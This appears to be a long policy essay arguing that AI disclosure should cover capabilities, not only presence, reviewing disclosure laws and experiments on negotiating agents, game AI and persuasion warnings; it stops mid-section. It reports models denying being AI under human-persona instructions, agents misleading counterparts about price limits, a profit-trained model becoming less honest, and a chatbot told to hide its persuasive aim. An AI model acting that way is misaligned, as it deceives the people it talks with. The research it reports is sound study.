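# Disclosing what the AI on the other side can do, not only that it is an AI

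## What people are told today and what more they could be told

AI disclosure rules are laws and guidelines that require companies to inform people about an AI system they are dealing with. Most require a presence notice, which tells people only that the voice or text comes from a machine. A smaller group of rules and proposals calls for capability disclosure, which tells people what the system infers about them, what its makers trained it to achieve, and how good it is at achieving it.

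Knowing what an AI system can do, and not only that it is an AI, matters most when the system works for somebody else. A customer choosing a phone contract or a voter discussing a tax plan with a chatbot may be dealing with a counterparty, which is a person, firm or AI system on the other side of a conversation, sale or negotiation whose interests may differ from theirs. Most adults have met enough human salespeople to have a rough idea of how skilled a good one is. They have much less experience to help them judge a chatbot, and its abilities may change with the next software update.

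### The rules on presence

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to build chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents so that people learn at the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems and market them under their own name, and agents are systems that act for someone, for example by negotiating or buying. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, deferred only some of the article's duties. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of official answers, lists one grace period, which covered machine-readable marks on the output of older systems and ended on 2 December 2026. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and fines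 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Providers are required to tell people very little. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a provider must make clear that the other party is artificial, for example with a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, insurance and AI companions, but requires no notice where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that the other party is artificial. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough.

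The Commission also rejects the bare statement that a system "uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most current chatbots), because users learn nothing from it about what the system does or what that means for them. This seems to me the right standard for a notice, but it applies more widely than the Commission applies it.

A customer who reads "You are interacting with an AI system" learns that the replies come from an AI, but not what the system is for or what it means for them.

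Two of the duties require slightly more than disclosing that an AI is present. In the Commission's reading, an AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, so that someone negotiating with it knows whose side it is on. A company that uses emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, though it need not explain why it uses it. The Act's definition covers only emotions or intentions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a sales chatbot that infers hesitation from typed words alone seems to need no such notice.

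California's bot law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, is older and narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot escapes liability, so the notice is more a defence than a general duty, and an operator with no intent to mislead does not need it. According to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), the law also exempts online platforms and defines a bot as an account whose activity is all, or substantially all, automated. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee on 29 August 2025. The current notice covers only the fact that the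 counterparty is a bot, although its skill also matters in selling and electioneering.

China's rules for humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers must inform users that they are interacting with AI, not a real person. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must add pop-up reminders, including one for every two hours of continuous use. But the rules apply only to services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service as expressly excluded. The rules also ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

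In the United States, most of the activity is in the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced there this year, and Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* notes that several legislatures have already passed disclosure laws. In Congress, H.R. 7757 would require a plain-language notice at the start of a user's first conversation and again whenever the user asks, according to IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human*. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June 2026, but that differences with the Senate's versions left the federal outcome unclear.

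H.R. 7757 has one clause that touches on ability. It would bar a chatbot from falsely claiming to be a licensed doctor or lawyer, which would stop a company from overstating what its system can do. But a company whose chatbot is unusually good at selling is tempted to keep quiet about it, and the clause would not require the company to disclose it.

### Why tell people at all

The Commission argues that presence notices help people make informed decisions, avoid relying on AI too much and adjust their trust. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Southampton, adds that people who don't know they are dealing with AI may share sensitive information, trust advice too much or fall for fraud. If they can never be sure whether a caller is human, they may come to suspect every caller. Signs of AI such as a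 robotic voice or stilted phrasing have largely disappeared, and companies now use AI on phone lines and messaging services where people expect a human.

People are not reliably told even that they are talking to an AI. Gausen and colleagues ran 7,000 text cases and 42,000 voice cases to test whether models would disclose that they were AI when a user asked. Disclosure rates were often high when the model had an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant. They dropped substantially when the instruction gave it a human persona, "a female called Jane", and an instruction never to say it was AI could remove disclosure almost entirely. The business that deploys a model can also leave off on-screen labels. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to build the honest answer into the model. They would still allow role-play, so a model could answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" but not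 to "Are you a human?"

The best-known early evidence that presence notices matter comes from telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut purchase rates by 79.7%.

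More recent experiments have had a different result: labeling a message as AI-made has not made it less persuasive. Luo and colleagues attributed the drop they found to how customers responded to the bot. Customers who knew about it were curt with it and perceived it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it had been selling as well as the company's proficient staff. They learned from the notice that the caller was a bot, but misjudged how well it could sell. In 2019 "bot" suggested something clumsy. Whatever the word suggests now, people still have to estimate the AI's skill themselves.

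### The loop behind the notice

The argument that presence is too little has a clear early statement in work by Louis Rosenberg, an AI entrepreneur who had filed a patent application on conversational advertising back in 2005. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, describes a cycle of four steps:

1. The system exerts some influence on the user.
2. It senses how the user reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics to have more effect.
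4. It repeats the first three steps, gradually increasing its influence.

Suppose a customer tells a chatbot that two years is a long time to be tied to a phone contract. Unlike a fixed advertisement, the chatbot can infer that the customer objects to the length rather than the price, mention an early-upgrade option, and check whether the next reply is more receptive.

Rosenberg describes persuasive chatbots in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback. A thermostat has a target temperature, a thermometer and a controller that turns the heating up or down. In a persuasive chatbot, the target is the sponsor's objective, the user's reactions replace the thermometer reading, and the AI system is the controller. A presence notice discloses that there is a controller, but not what its target is, which user reactions it detects or how well it works.

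Rosenberg considers the objection that human salespeople already do all this. He answers that AI systems will be more perceptive, because they can detect fleeting facial expressions, changes in complexion and widening pupils. They will also store what worked on each person, and their makers will probably train them on sales tactics and psychology. These were forecasts in a short workshop paper, unsupported by any experiment. Reading faces and pupils is irrelevant to a typed chat, though the four steps can work with words alone. The points about memory and training are harder to dismiss, because a chatbot's operator can learn from every conversation the chatbot has held, while a customer might meet a given salesperson only once or twice.

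Rosenberg recommended that regulators consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes, for instance by barring them from tracking emotional reactions through voice, face or other biometrics. He did not ask for a fuller notice. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he also called for a ban on using real-time human feedback, including verbal reactions, to persuade. That article does not propose disclosure either.

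The narrower version of the ban, on biometric tracking, would still let a chatbot adapt its replies to what a person types. The broader version, on using verbal reactions, would seem to catch any sales chatbot that answers a customer's objection, which nearly every useful one does. If lawmakers settle for something like the narrower version, much of this adaptation stays legal, and the case for disclosure applies to whatever is still allowed.

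Other campaigners have also favored restrictions over disclosure. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law written by the privacy group EPIC with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, would require a notice that chatbots are not human and restrict the use of personal data and chat logs, including for targeted advertising. In terms of the loop, these restrictions make some of the data stored by the sensors unavailable. Legislators and some researchers have sought to tell people more. New York requires a notice when a seller uses personal data to set a price by algorithm, and some researchers want AI agents to carry IDs that could include information about their capabilities.

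### Six notices for one chatbot

Imagine a phone company whose website chatbot sells 24-month contracts. The company could show its customers any of six notices. The figures below are invented.

| Notice | What the customer would read |
|---|---|
| Presence | "You are chatting with an AI system." |
| Intent | "This AI system's task is to sell you a 24-month contract." |
| Profiling | "This AI system uses your past bills and what you type here to estimate the highest price you would accept." |
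| Tuning | "We trained this AI system on past sales chats so that more customers would sign." |
| Strength | "In our tests, 18 in 100 customers who used this chat signed a contract, against 11 in 100 who read the same offers on a web page." |
| Outcome | "Of customers who bought through this chat last year, 41 in 100 paid more than they would have on our cheapest suitable plan." |

The last four are capability disclosures. The intent notice is more useful than the presence notice, and companies could adopt it right away, but it discloses the AI's objective rather than its ability. If two chatbots were both instructed to sell the contract, and one was hopeless at it while the other was better than any of the company's salespeople, their intent notices would be identical. A customer who reads one has reason to be on guard, but cannot tell how guarded to be.

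Intent and tuning notices are easy to confuse because the company names a goal in both. The tuning notice adds that someone worked on making the system better at reaching that goal. This work is often post-training, the further training of a finished language model to change how it behaves, but it can also be done through instructions. A one-line instruction to sell the contract belongs in an intent notice, while ten pages on answering each common objection, revised after every month's sales figures, would belong in a tuning notice. A law would have to specify how to classify the cases in between. Even a clear tuning notice doesn't tell people whether the work succeeded, and some training achieves very little.

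A strength notice gives a figure for how good the chatbot is at getting customers to sign, which is the company's goal, while an outcome notice gives a figure for how those customers fared. A chatbot could be very good at selling a contract that suits nearly everyone who buys it, or mediocre at selling a terrible one, so the strength figure alone doesn't show whether customers fare well. The outcome figure would probably be more useful to someone deciding whether to sign, though someone deciding whether to start the conversation at all might prefer the strength figure.

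### Three questions for any notice

Whether any of these sentences is worth showing on the screen depends on whether anyone can measure and check the information, whether people understand it, and whether it changes what happens to them.

Presence is easy to measure because the answer is yes or no and a tester can ask the system, as Gausen and colleagues did. The phone company's figure of 18 in 100 customers signing is much harder to measure, because it depends on which customers took part and what the company compared the chat with. The same chatbot would look more impressive compared with a web page than with a trained human seller. If the company then updates the model, the figure describes the old version. A tuning notice needs no figure, but an outsider could not confirm it without seeing the company's training records or instructions. For the outcome notice, the company already has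 the bills, but someone still has to decide what counts as a suitable plan, and the company has an interest in the answer.

A correct figure can still mislead readers. "18 in 100 signed, against 11" is meant to warn customers that the chatbot is persuasive, but a hurried customer could read it as a recommendation, assuming that people who used the chat must have liked what they found. A customer may understand from the profiling notice that the system estimates the highest price they would accept, yet not know whether the estimate is accurate or what to do about it.

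Customers may also understand the notices without changing what they do. Someone who needs a phone by Friday may read all six, agree with them and sign anyway. A notice can also have an effect when no customer reads it. For example, a journalist could read the outcome notice, and the company could then retrain its chatbot to avoid publishing 41 in 100 again next year. Even when customers do change their behaviour, they don't necessarily benefit. Luo and colleagues found a very large fall in purchases, but their figure doesn't show whether the customers who turned the bot down were better off without what it was selling.

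## Stronger and weaker AI opponents: a marketplace and a video game

A strength notice is useful only if an AI system's skill changes how people fare and they can't judge that skill for themselves. The best evidence on both points comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of the company's employees. The models bargained with one another, so each employee's results depended on both their own agent and the other side's.

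### What a better agent was worth

In December 2025, 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for an agent and gave each volunteer a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

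Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market was real, meaning that people would hand over the goods their agents sold. It was an all-Opus market, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The volunteers could watch two of the markets on Slack, but nobody told them which market was real or how the markets differed until they had filled in a survey at the end.

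Someone who sells a bike normally gets one price and never learns what a better negotiator would have got. In the marketplace, the same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus negotiated for the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked $60 for the ruby and let several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked $40 and came down.

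The table compares the two models across the whole experiment. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal.

| What Anthropic compared | Result for Opus against Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
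| Price received as a seller, same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer, same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| People who had both models and preferred their Opus results | 17 of 28 | 0.345 |

The median price in these markets was $12, so a good agent was worth roughly a fifth of the price of a typical item to either the buyer or the seller. The $2.68 and $2.45 come from a statistical model of all 782 deals in the four markets. They are a little less certain than the $3.64 because Anthropic randomly assigned a model to each person in the mixed markets but could not choose which deals went through. If Opus was better at spotting good opportunities, some of its apparent skill at haggling was skill at shopping around, though the volunteer gets the same money either way.

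The volunteers controlled how their agents bargained, but it made little difference. Some asked for a hard negotiator, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. A notice disclosing an agent's intent would not have shown whether the agent was Opus or Haiku.

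### Why people could not see the gap

After the trading, the volunteers saw and rated their results from all four markets. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Anthropic did not design the experiment to explain this, but a few features of the market would hide the gap from almost anyone. Second-hand goods have no obvious right price, so selling a board game for $10 looks fair to both sides even if a better agent would have got $12.50. Anthropic also asked volunteers to judge fairness by comparing the buyer with the seller, but the loss shows up only in a comparison with the deal a better agent would have made.

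The sums were also small. Each deal has two sides, so 186 deals among 69 people comes to between five and six per person. At about $2.50 per deal, a weaker agent cost its user roughly $14 in worse prices. The four sets of results also contained different goods. Someone who got a bike through Haiku and a plush dog through Opus might sensibly prefer the Haiku set, even after overpaying for the bike. Some of those 11 people may have noticed the prices but cared more about which goods they got.

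People can sometimes tell better agents from worse ones. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants corrected an agent's mistakes and then decided whether to hand a task over to it. Among those who saw demonstrations that highlighted contrasts in how agents behaved, the people who delegated had better agents than the people who didn't. There was no such difference in the other groups. But the study used a task designed to make bad moves fairly easy to spot. A bad deal in a marketplace is much harder to spot because it looks like any other sale.

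Anthropic's survey makes it unlikely that the difference was obvious, but it doesn't prove that people were blind to it. Seventeen of 28 people, or 61%, preferred the better agent. With so few people, a statistical test can't distinguish that from a coin toss, but it can't rule out a real majority either. The satisfaction ratings also leaned slightly towards Opus. The price results rest on hundreds of deals and the survey on a few dozen people, so the survey could easily have missed a faint awareness of the gap.

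The volunteers were also an unusual group, since they worked for the company that makes Claude and were trading with colleagues using money their employer had given them. Anthropic notes that the market was not especially competitive. Companies bargaining with strangers would have more reason to press an advantage, which might widen the gap in prices. However, a professional buyer with records of past prices would be better able to notice the gap.

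### Why one rating is not enough

Other negotiation studies suggest that giving each agent a published strength rating, like a chess player's, would often mislead people. Such a rating is an obvious remedy if stronger agents get better prices and their users' opponents can't tell. These studies are nearly all simulations, in which nobody owns the goods, but they vary far more conditions than Anthropic could.

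The same model can be a strong seller and an unremarkable buyer. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes, each as both buyer and seller. When the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was selling, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points, but when it was buying, changing the seller's model moved the discount by as much as 14.9 points. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer took in about 9.5% less than a strong seller would have, while weak buyers facing a strong seller paid about 2% more.

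Project Deal shows no such imbalance, since Opus was worth almost as much to buyers as to sellers. Zhu and colleagues used older models, which may explain part of the difference. It may also matter that both of their agents knew the product's retail price, which gave even a buyer that negotiated badly some protection against paying far too much. In Project Deal, some items, such as a hand-painted cardboard jack-o'-lantern, had no retail price.

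Even within one role, the ranking depends on the measure. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the nine at defending its price, but it closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 made the most profit overall. A family selling its only house would therefore have reason to hire a different agent than a shop with a full warehouse would, or to worry about a different one on the other side.

How well a buyer agent performs also depends on the user's budget. Buyer agents bargained less when they had money to spare, and the average discount fell by nearly nine points between the tightest budgets and the most generous. Some told the seller their budget early and then paid more than the list price. A rating measured on tight budgets would overstate how well those agents serve somebody who can afford the full price.

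A larger study casts doubt on how much model tier matters. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They separately measured the total gain from a deal and how the two sides split it. Better models reliably produced a larger total, but they affected the split much less than patience did. Patience is a number in the agent's instructions that sets how fast a deal loses value for the agent as talks continue. At a patience of 0.9, each extra round reduces the agent's payoff by 10%, and at 0.4 by 60%.

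Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience and 8% to model tier. But all the factors in the calculation together explained only about 15% of the variation, and the choice of provider was not among them. The direct comparisons are easier to interpret. When top models from different companies met, the buyer took 80.6% of the gains if it was the patient side and 46.1% if the seller was. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two companies' models moved the split by 7 to 18 points, and swapping them between a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model moved it by about 17.

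This makes patience the biggest influence on who gains, followed by provider and model tier, which matter about equally. That seems to conflict with Project Deal, where the instructions hardly mattered. But a request to "lowball at first" is about style, whereas the patience number is part of the formula the agent is supposed to maximise, and in this study both agents knew both numbers. A company could quickly change its agent's patience number without changing the model or its rating.

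The opponent can also distort a rating. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the gains. Much of that apparent strength came from the copy's weakness as a seller, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% when it sold to other companies' models. Liang and Xu accept Project Deal's lesson for models from the same company, where the stronger model in their own tests also won a larger share in both roles. Across companies, they found that the more capable model did not always do better. They did not test any Claude models, so the two results can both be right.

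An agent's results can also depend on whether its user is present. The agents in Project Deal worked entirely alone, which Anthropic does not recommend for real use. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared the payouts of eight models with and without the user present. In a simple buying and selling game, all eight got higher payouts for their users when the user was there. In two other games, the average difference was close to zero. In a game about a service contract, the user's presence raised the payout for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it for the larger Claude Sonnet 5. Tests of unattended agents may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents perform under supervision.

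### Knowing the other side is not the same as beating it

Profiling notices would matter most if an agent with more information about the other side gets a better deal, but current models often fail to use that information.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate the purchase of a car on ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some trials they gave the seller's agent a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. The agent usually described these correctly in its written reasoning, then moved its offers towards them without getting much in return. On a scale where 0 is the point of walking away and 1 is a perfect deal, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 with the list, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

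The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also tried making each agent state, before every offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in exchange. The resulting deals were no more efficient, and informed agents more often failed to agree.

Most of that work used a single model, but *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a similar pattern in five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents traded cheap groceries, and in some trials only one side knew the other's price limit. With every model, the uninformed side did better. When two copies of Opus 4.7 bargained and only the seller was informed, the buyer took 69% of the available gains and the seller 28%, with the rest lost to failed deals. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed agents opened by asking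 for more than the other side could accept. The informed agents opened closer to the middle and conceded more. They also misled the other side about their own limits, but didn't gain from it.

If a phone company's chatbot runs on an ordinary model, estimating the highest price a customer would accept may help the company surprisingly little, though a customer who reads about the estimate might think they are bound to lose. Customers can't assume the same of a model the company has trained to bargain. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model by rewarding it for profit, it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. This is a reason to show a tuning notice alongside a profiling notice, because the same data may be harmless in one system and expensive for the customer in another.

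Together with the results on role, patience and opponent, this leaves little reason to use a general rating for negotiating skill. A narrower figure is easier to defend, such as "18 in 100 customers who used this chat signed a contract". It covers one system, in one role, dealing with ordinary customers about one product, so most of the variables in these studies are already fixed. Even this figure is hard to measure. Where agents bargain on both sides, each agent would also need a way to verify which model the other was running, and its user would need to know how their own agent compares.

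### Telling players that the AI is superhuman

Participants in these experiments were not told how strong the other side was. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025), by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO and UNSW Sydney, studied this kind of disclosure in StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which opponents build armies and fight in real time. An AI player can issue commands far faster than any human. The researchers told only some participants that their opponent had superhuman abilities.

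Most of the study's statistics come from answers that Google's Gemini model wrote for invented players, called personas. Each persona had a card listing its skill, habits and biases, such as overreacting to recent losses. The study also had 32 human players. Both groups rated the AI from 1 to 5 on fairness, trust and toxicity (how hostile or condescending it seemed).

| Participants | Fairness: not told | Fairness: told | Trust: not told | Trust: told |
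|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice and intermediate personas | 1.85 | 3.65 | 2.45 | 4.50 |
| Expert personas | 1.55 | 3.45 | 1.70 | 4.35 |
| Human novices | 3.50 | 2.20 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| Human intermediates | 4.25 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Human experts | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.60 |

The personas became much less suspicious when they knew what they were facing. During the match, the AI announced that its analysis gave the player a 90% probability of defeat. Expert personas who hadn't been warned took this as an outrageous taunt, while those who had treated it more like a calculation. The experts' average toxicity rating fell from 5.00 without the warning to 2.70 with it.

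The human players did not respond the same way. At every level of skill, those who knew that the AI was superhuman rated it as less fair than did those who played a superhuman AI without knowing. Their toxicity ratings were also slightly higher, at 2.60 against 2.00. Chua and colleagues suggest that people who don't know about an opponent's advantage may not feel disadvantaged by it. That fits Project Deal, where Haiku's users lost money and rated their deals as fair. A drop in perceived fairness is therefore not an argument against a strength notice, since the players who knew had better grounds for their opinion.

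Trust rose among the human novices and experts who knew, but not among the intermediates. Chua and colleagues interpret the higher trust as over-reliance on the statement players had been given. But the trust question covered both wanting another match and relying on the AI's insights to improve, and someone who has just lost to a brilliant opponent might reasonably want to do either. A better test of over-reliance would count how often players followed bad advice.

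The most worrying result for anyone who favours strength notices is defeatism. Some experienced players who knew that the AI was superhuman decided they couldn't win and settled for smaller goals, such as delaying their defeat. This was reasonable if the AI really was unbeatable, but if it had weaknesses, the notice helped it by discouraging players from looking for them. A customer who believes that a sales chatbot always wins might accept its first offer for the same reason, although the customer, unlike the StarCraft players, can buy elsewhere.

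All of this evidence is weak. Dividing 32 people among three skill levels and three versions of the experiment leaves fewer than four in each group on average, and Chua and colleagues report no significance tests for the human ratings. They don't say how many players gave up on winning, and they often leave unclear whether "players" means people or personas. The paper also contradicts itself by attributing the same persona ratings to a human-level opponent in one place and a superhuman one in another, and by citing the same test result as both a rise and a fall in experts' trust.

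The persona results are best treated as Gemini's guesses about how players would react. On fairness, where human ratings are available for comparison, the guesses went in the wrong direction. The players also received only a label, with no win rate or other figure to judge their chances by. People might be more likely to give up against an opponent described as "superhuman" than against one that "wins 70 matches in 100 against players at your level".

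## Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them

Unlike StarCraft players, who know that their opponent is trying to beat them, people who chat with an AI system may not know that it is trying to change their minds. A warning about its aim could therefore help them, even without describing the system's skill. In 2026, three teams published experiments on such warnings, with 6,720 participants in total. The warnings cut persuasion on political questions by about half but had much less effect on people choosing a book.

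These warnings are based on persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them and of how. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out a model of it in 1994. A shopper who recognises "only two left at this price" as a sales tactic stops treating it as plain information, and may look for flaws in whatever the seller says next. On this account, a notice helps only if it tells people something they don't already know, so it would not help to tell them that a shampoo advert is meant to sell shampoo.

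Psychologists studied the effect of warning people that someone will try to persuade them, called forewarning, long before chatbots. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the results of earlier experiments. Warned people bolstered their own views and resisted when the persuasive message arrived, or when the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences. On topics they cared less about, a warning could move them towards the message before they heard it. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that a warning can threaten either people's attitudes or their self-image, and that people respond differently to each threat.

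### What an AI label changes

A presence notice reveals who or what is speaking but not why, so it should add little persuasion knowledge. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* by giving 1,601 Americans a written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some nothing about the author. The messages changed people's stated attitudes by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label altered that effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, which is well within chance.

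Most readers learned something from the label. Without it, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, and they changed their views just as much as readers who saw no label.

The same thing happened in conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others were told their partner was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and the "expert". In the "expert" group, 21% suspected an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

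Other researchers have found that AI labels do have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message don't always match how much it changes their views, which may explain part of the conflict between findings. It doesn't explain the result of Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot, and their beliefs weakened more when they thought they were talking to a human. An AI label may therefore sometimes slightly reduce a chatbot's influence.

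Labels have a larger effect on images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and it stops being evidence once people know that an AI made it, whereas the strength of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

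### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

The closest test of the EU's new rule took place the week before the rule took effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 UK adults to rate a policy, discuss it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rate it again. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and argued for the policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. To make it a strong persuader, they used the most persuasive instructions from an earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, along with 60 policies from that study on which people had changed their minds relatively easily. The chatbot had to use facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

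One group saw a plain chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, which they could not dismiss for ten seconds, and then chatted between two banners with the same information. A third group also saw the badge, but their card added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". It gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to hide its aim, and quoted the instructions. This was an unusually frank intent notice. The chatbot had no information about which group it was talking to.

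Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent notice.

An ordinary significance test could not have shown that the label was ineffective, because a nonsignificant result can also mean that the study missed a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero, and they then tested whether the results ruled out a larger one. After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the label changed the persuasion effect by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within the limits, so the label may have had a small effect, but the results rule out one as large as 3.7 points.

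People learned almost nothing from the label because they already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group without a label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% even remembered a label they had never seen. People did notice the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it. Most of Gallegos and colleagues' readers, by contrast, did not know who had written their message until they saw a label, but the label did not reduce persuasion in that study either.

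People who saw the intent notice responded much as the theory of persuasion knowledge predicts. They were more aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them, looked harder for flaws in its arguments and rated it about five points colder on a 100-point scale, though they were not significantly angrier. During the chat, 15.5% openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They also chatted slightly longer, so the smaller effect didn't come from people cutting the conversation short.

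Even so, people who could see the chatbot's instructions moved 6.3 points. Inattention may be part of the reason, as about a fifth of them could not correctly recall the notice afterwards. They may also have learned relevant facts from the chatbot, which would give them a reason to change their minds even if they knew it was trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the chatbot's factual claims through an AI fact-checking system, which rated 95.7% of them as accurate.

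The experiment can't show which part of the notice reduced persuasion, because everyone in the third group saw the aim, the method and the secrecy together. The line about secrecy may have mattered a great deal, since a campaign that orders its chatbot to hide its purpose gives people a reason for distrust that an open campaign would not. A notice for an open campaign might therefore reduce persuasion by less than half.

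The intent notice also hurt the campaign's reputation. People who saw it rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw only the label. They were also more willing to penalise the campaign, by 0.35 points, when asked questions such as whether the public should hold such organisations accountable. The label alone brought no such penalty. These shifts are modest, but they give a campaign that expects them a reason to rewrite its chatbot's instructions before any voter reads them.

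A campaign also has a reason to make its chatbot's instructions look harmless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who model their proposal for fuller notices on the EU's rules on political advertising, accept that a notice is only as truthful as the organisation that supplies it, and want such notices to be binding and open to audit. Auditing the instructions alone would not be enough, because a campaign could use post-training to make a model more persuasive and then give it a bland one-line instruction to discuss the policy. Voters would find nothing alarming in that line, so only a notice disclosing the post-training would alert them.

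### A warning about chatbots in general

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice requires a campaign to publish its instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a notice that is much easier to provide, a short paragraph about language models in general. It warned that models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. It did not describe the chatbot participants were about to talk to.

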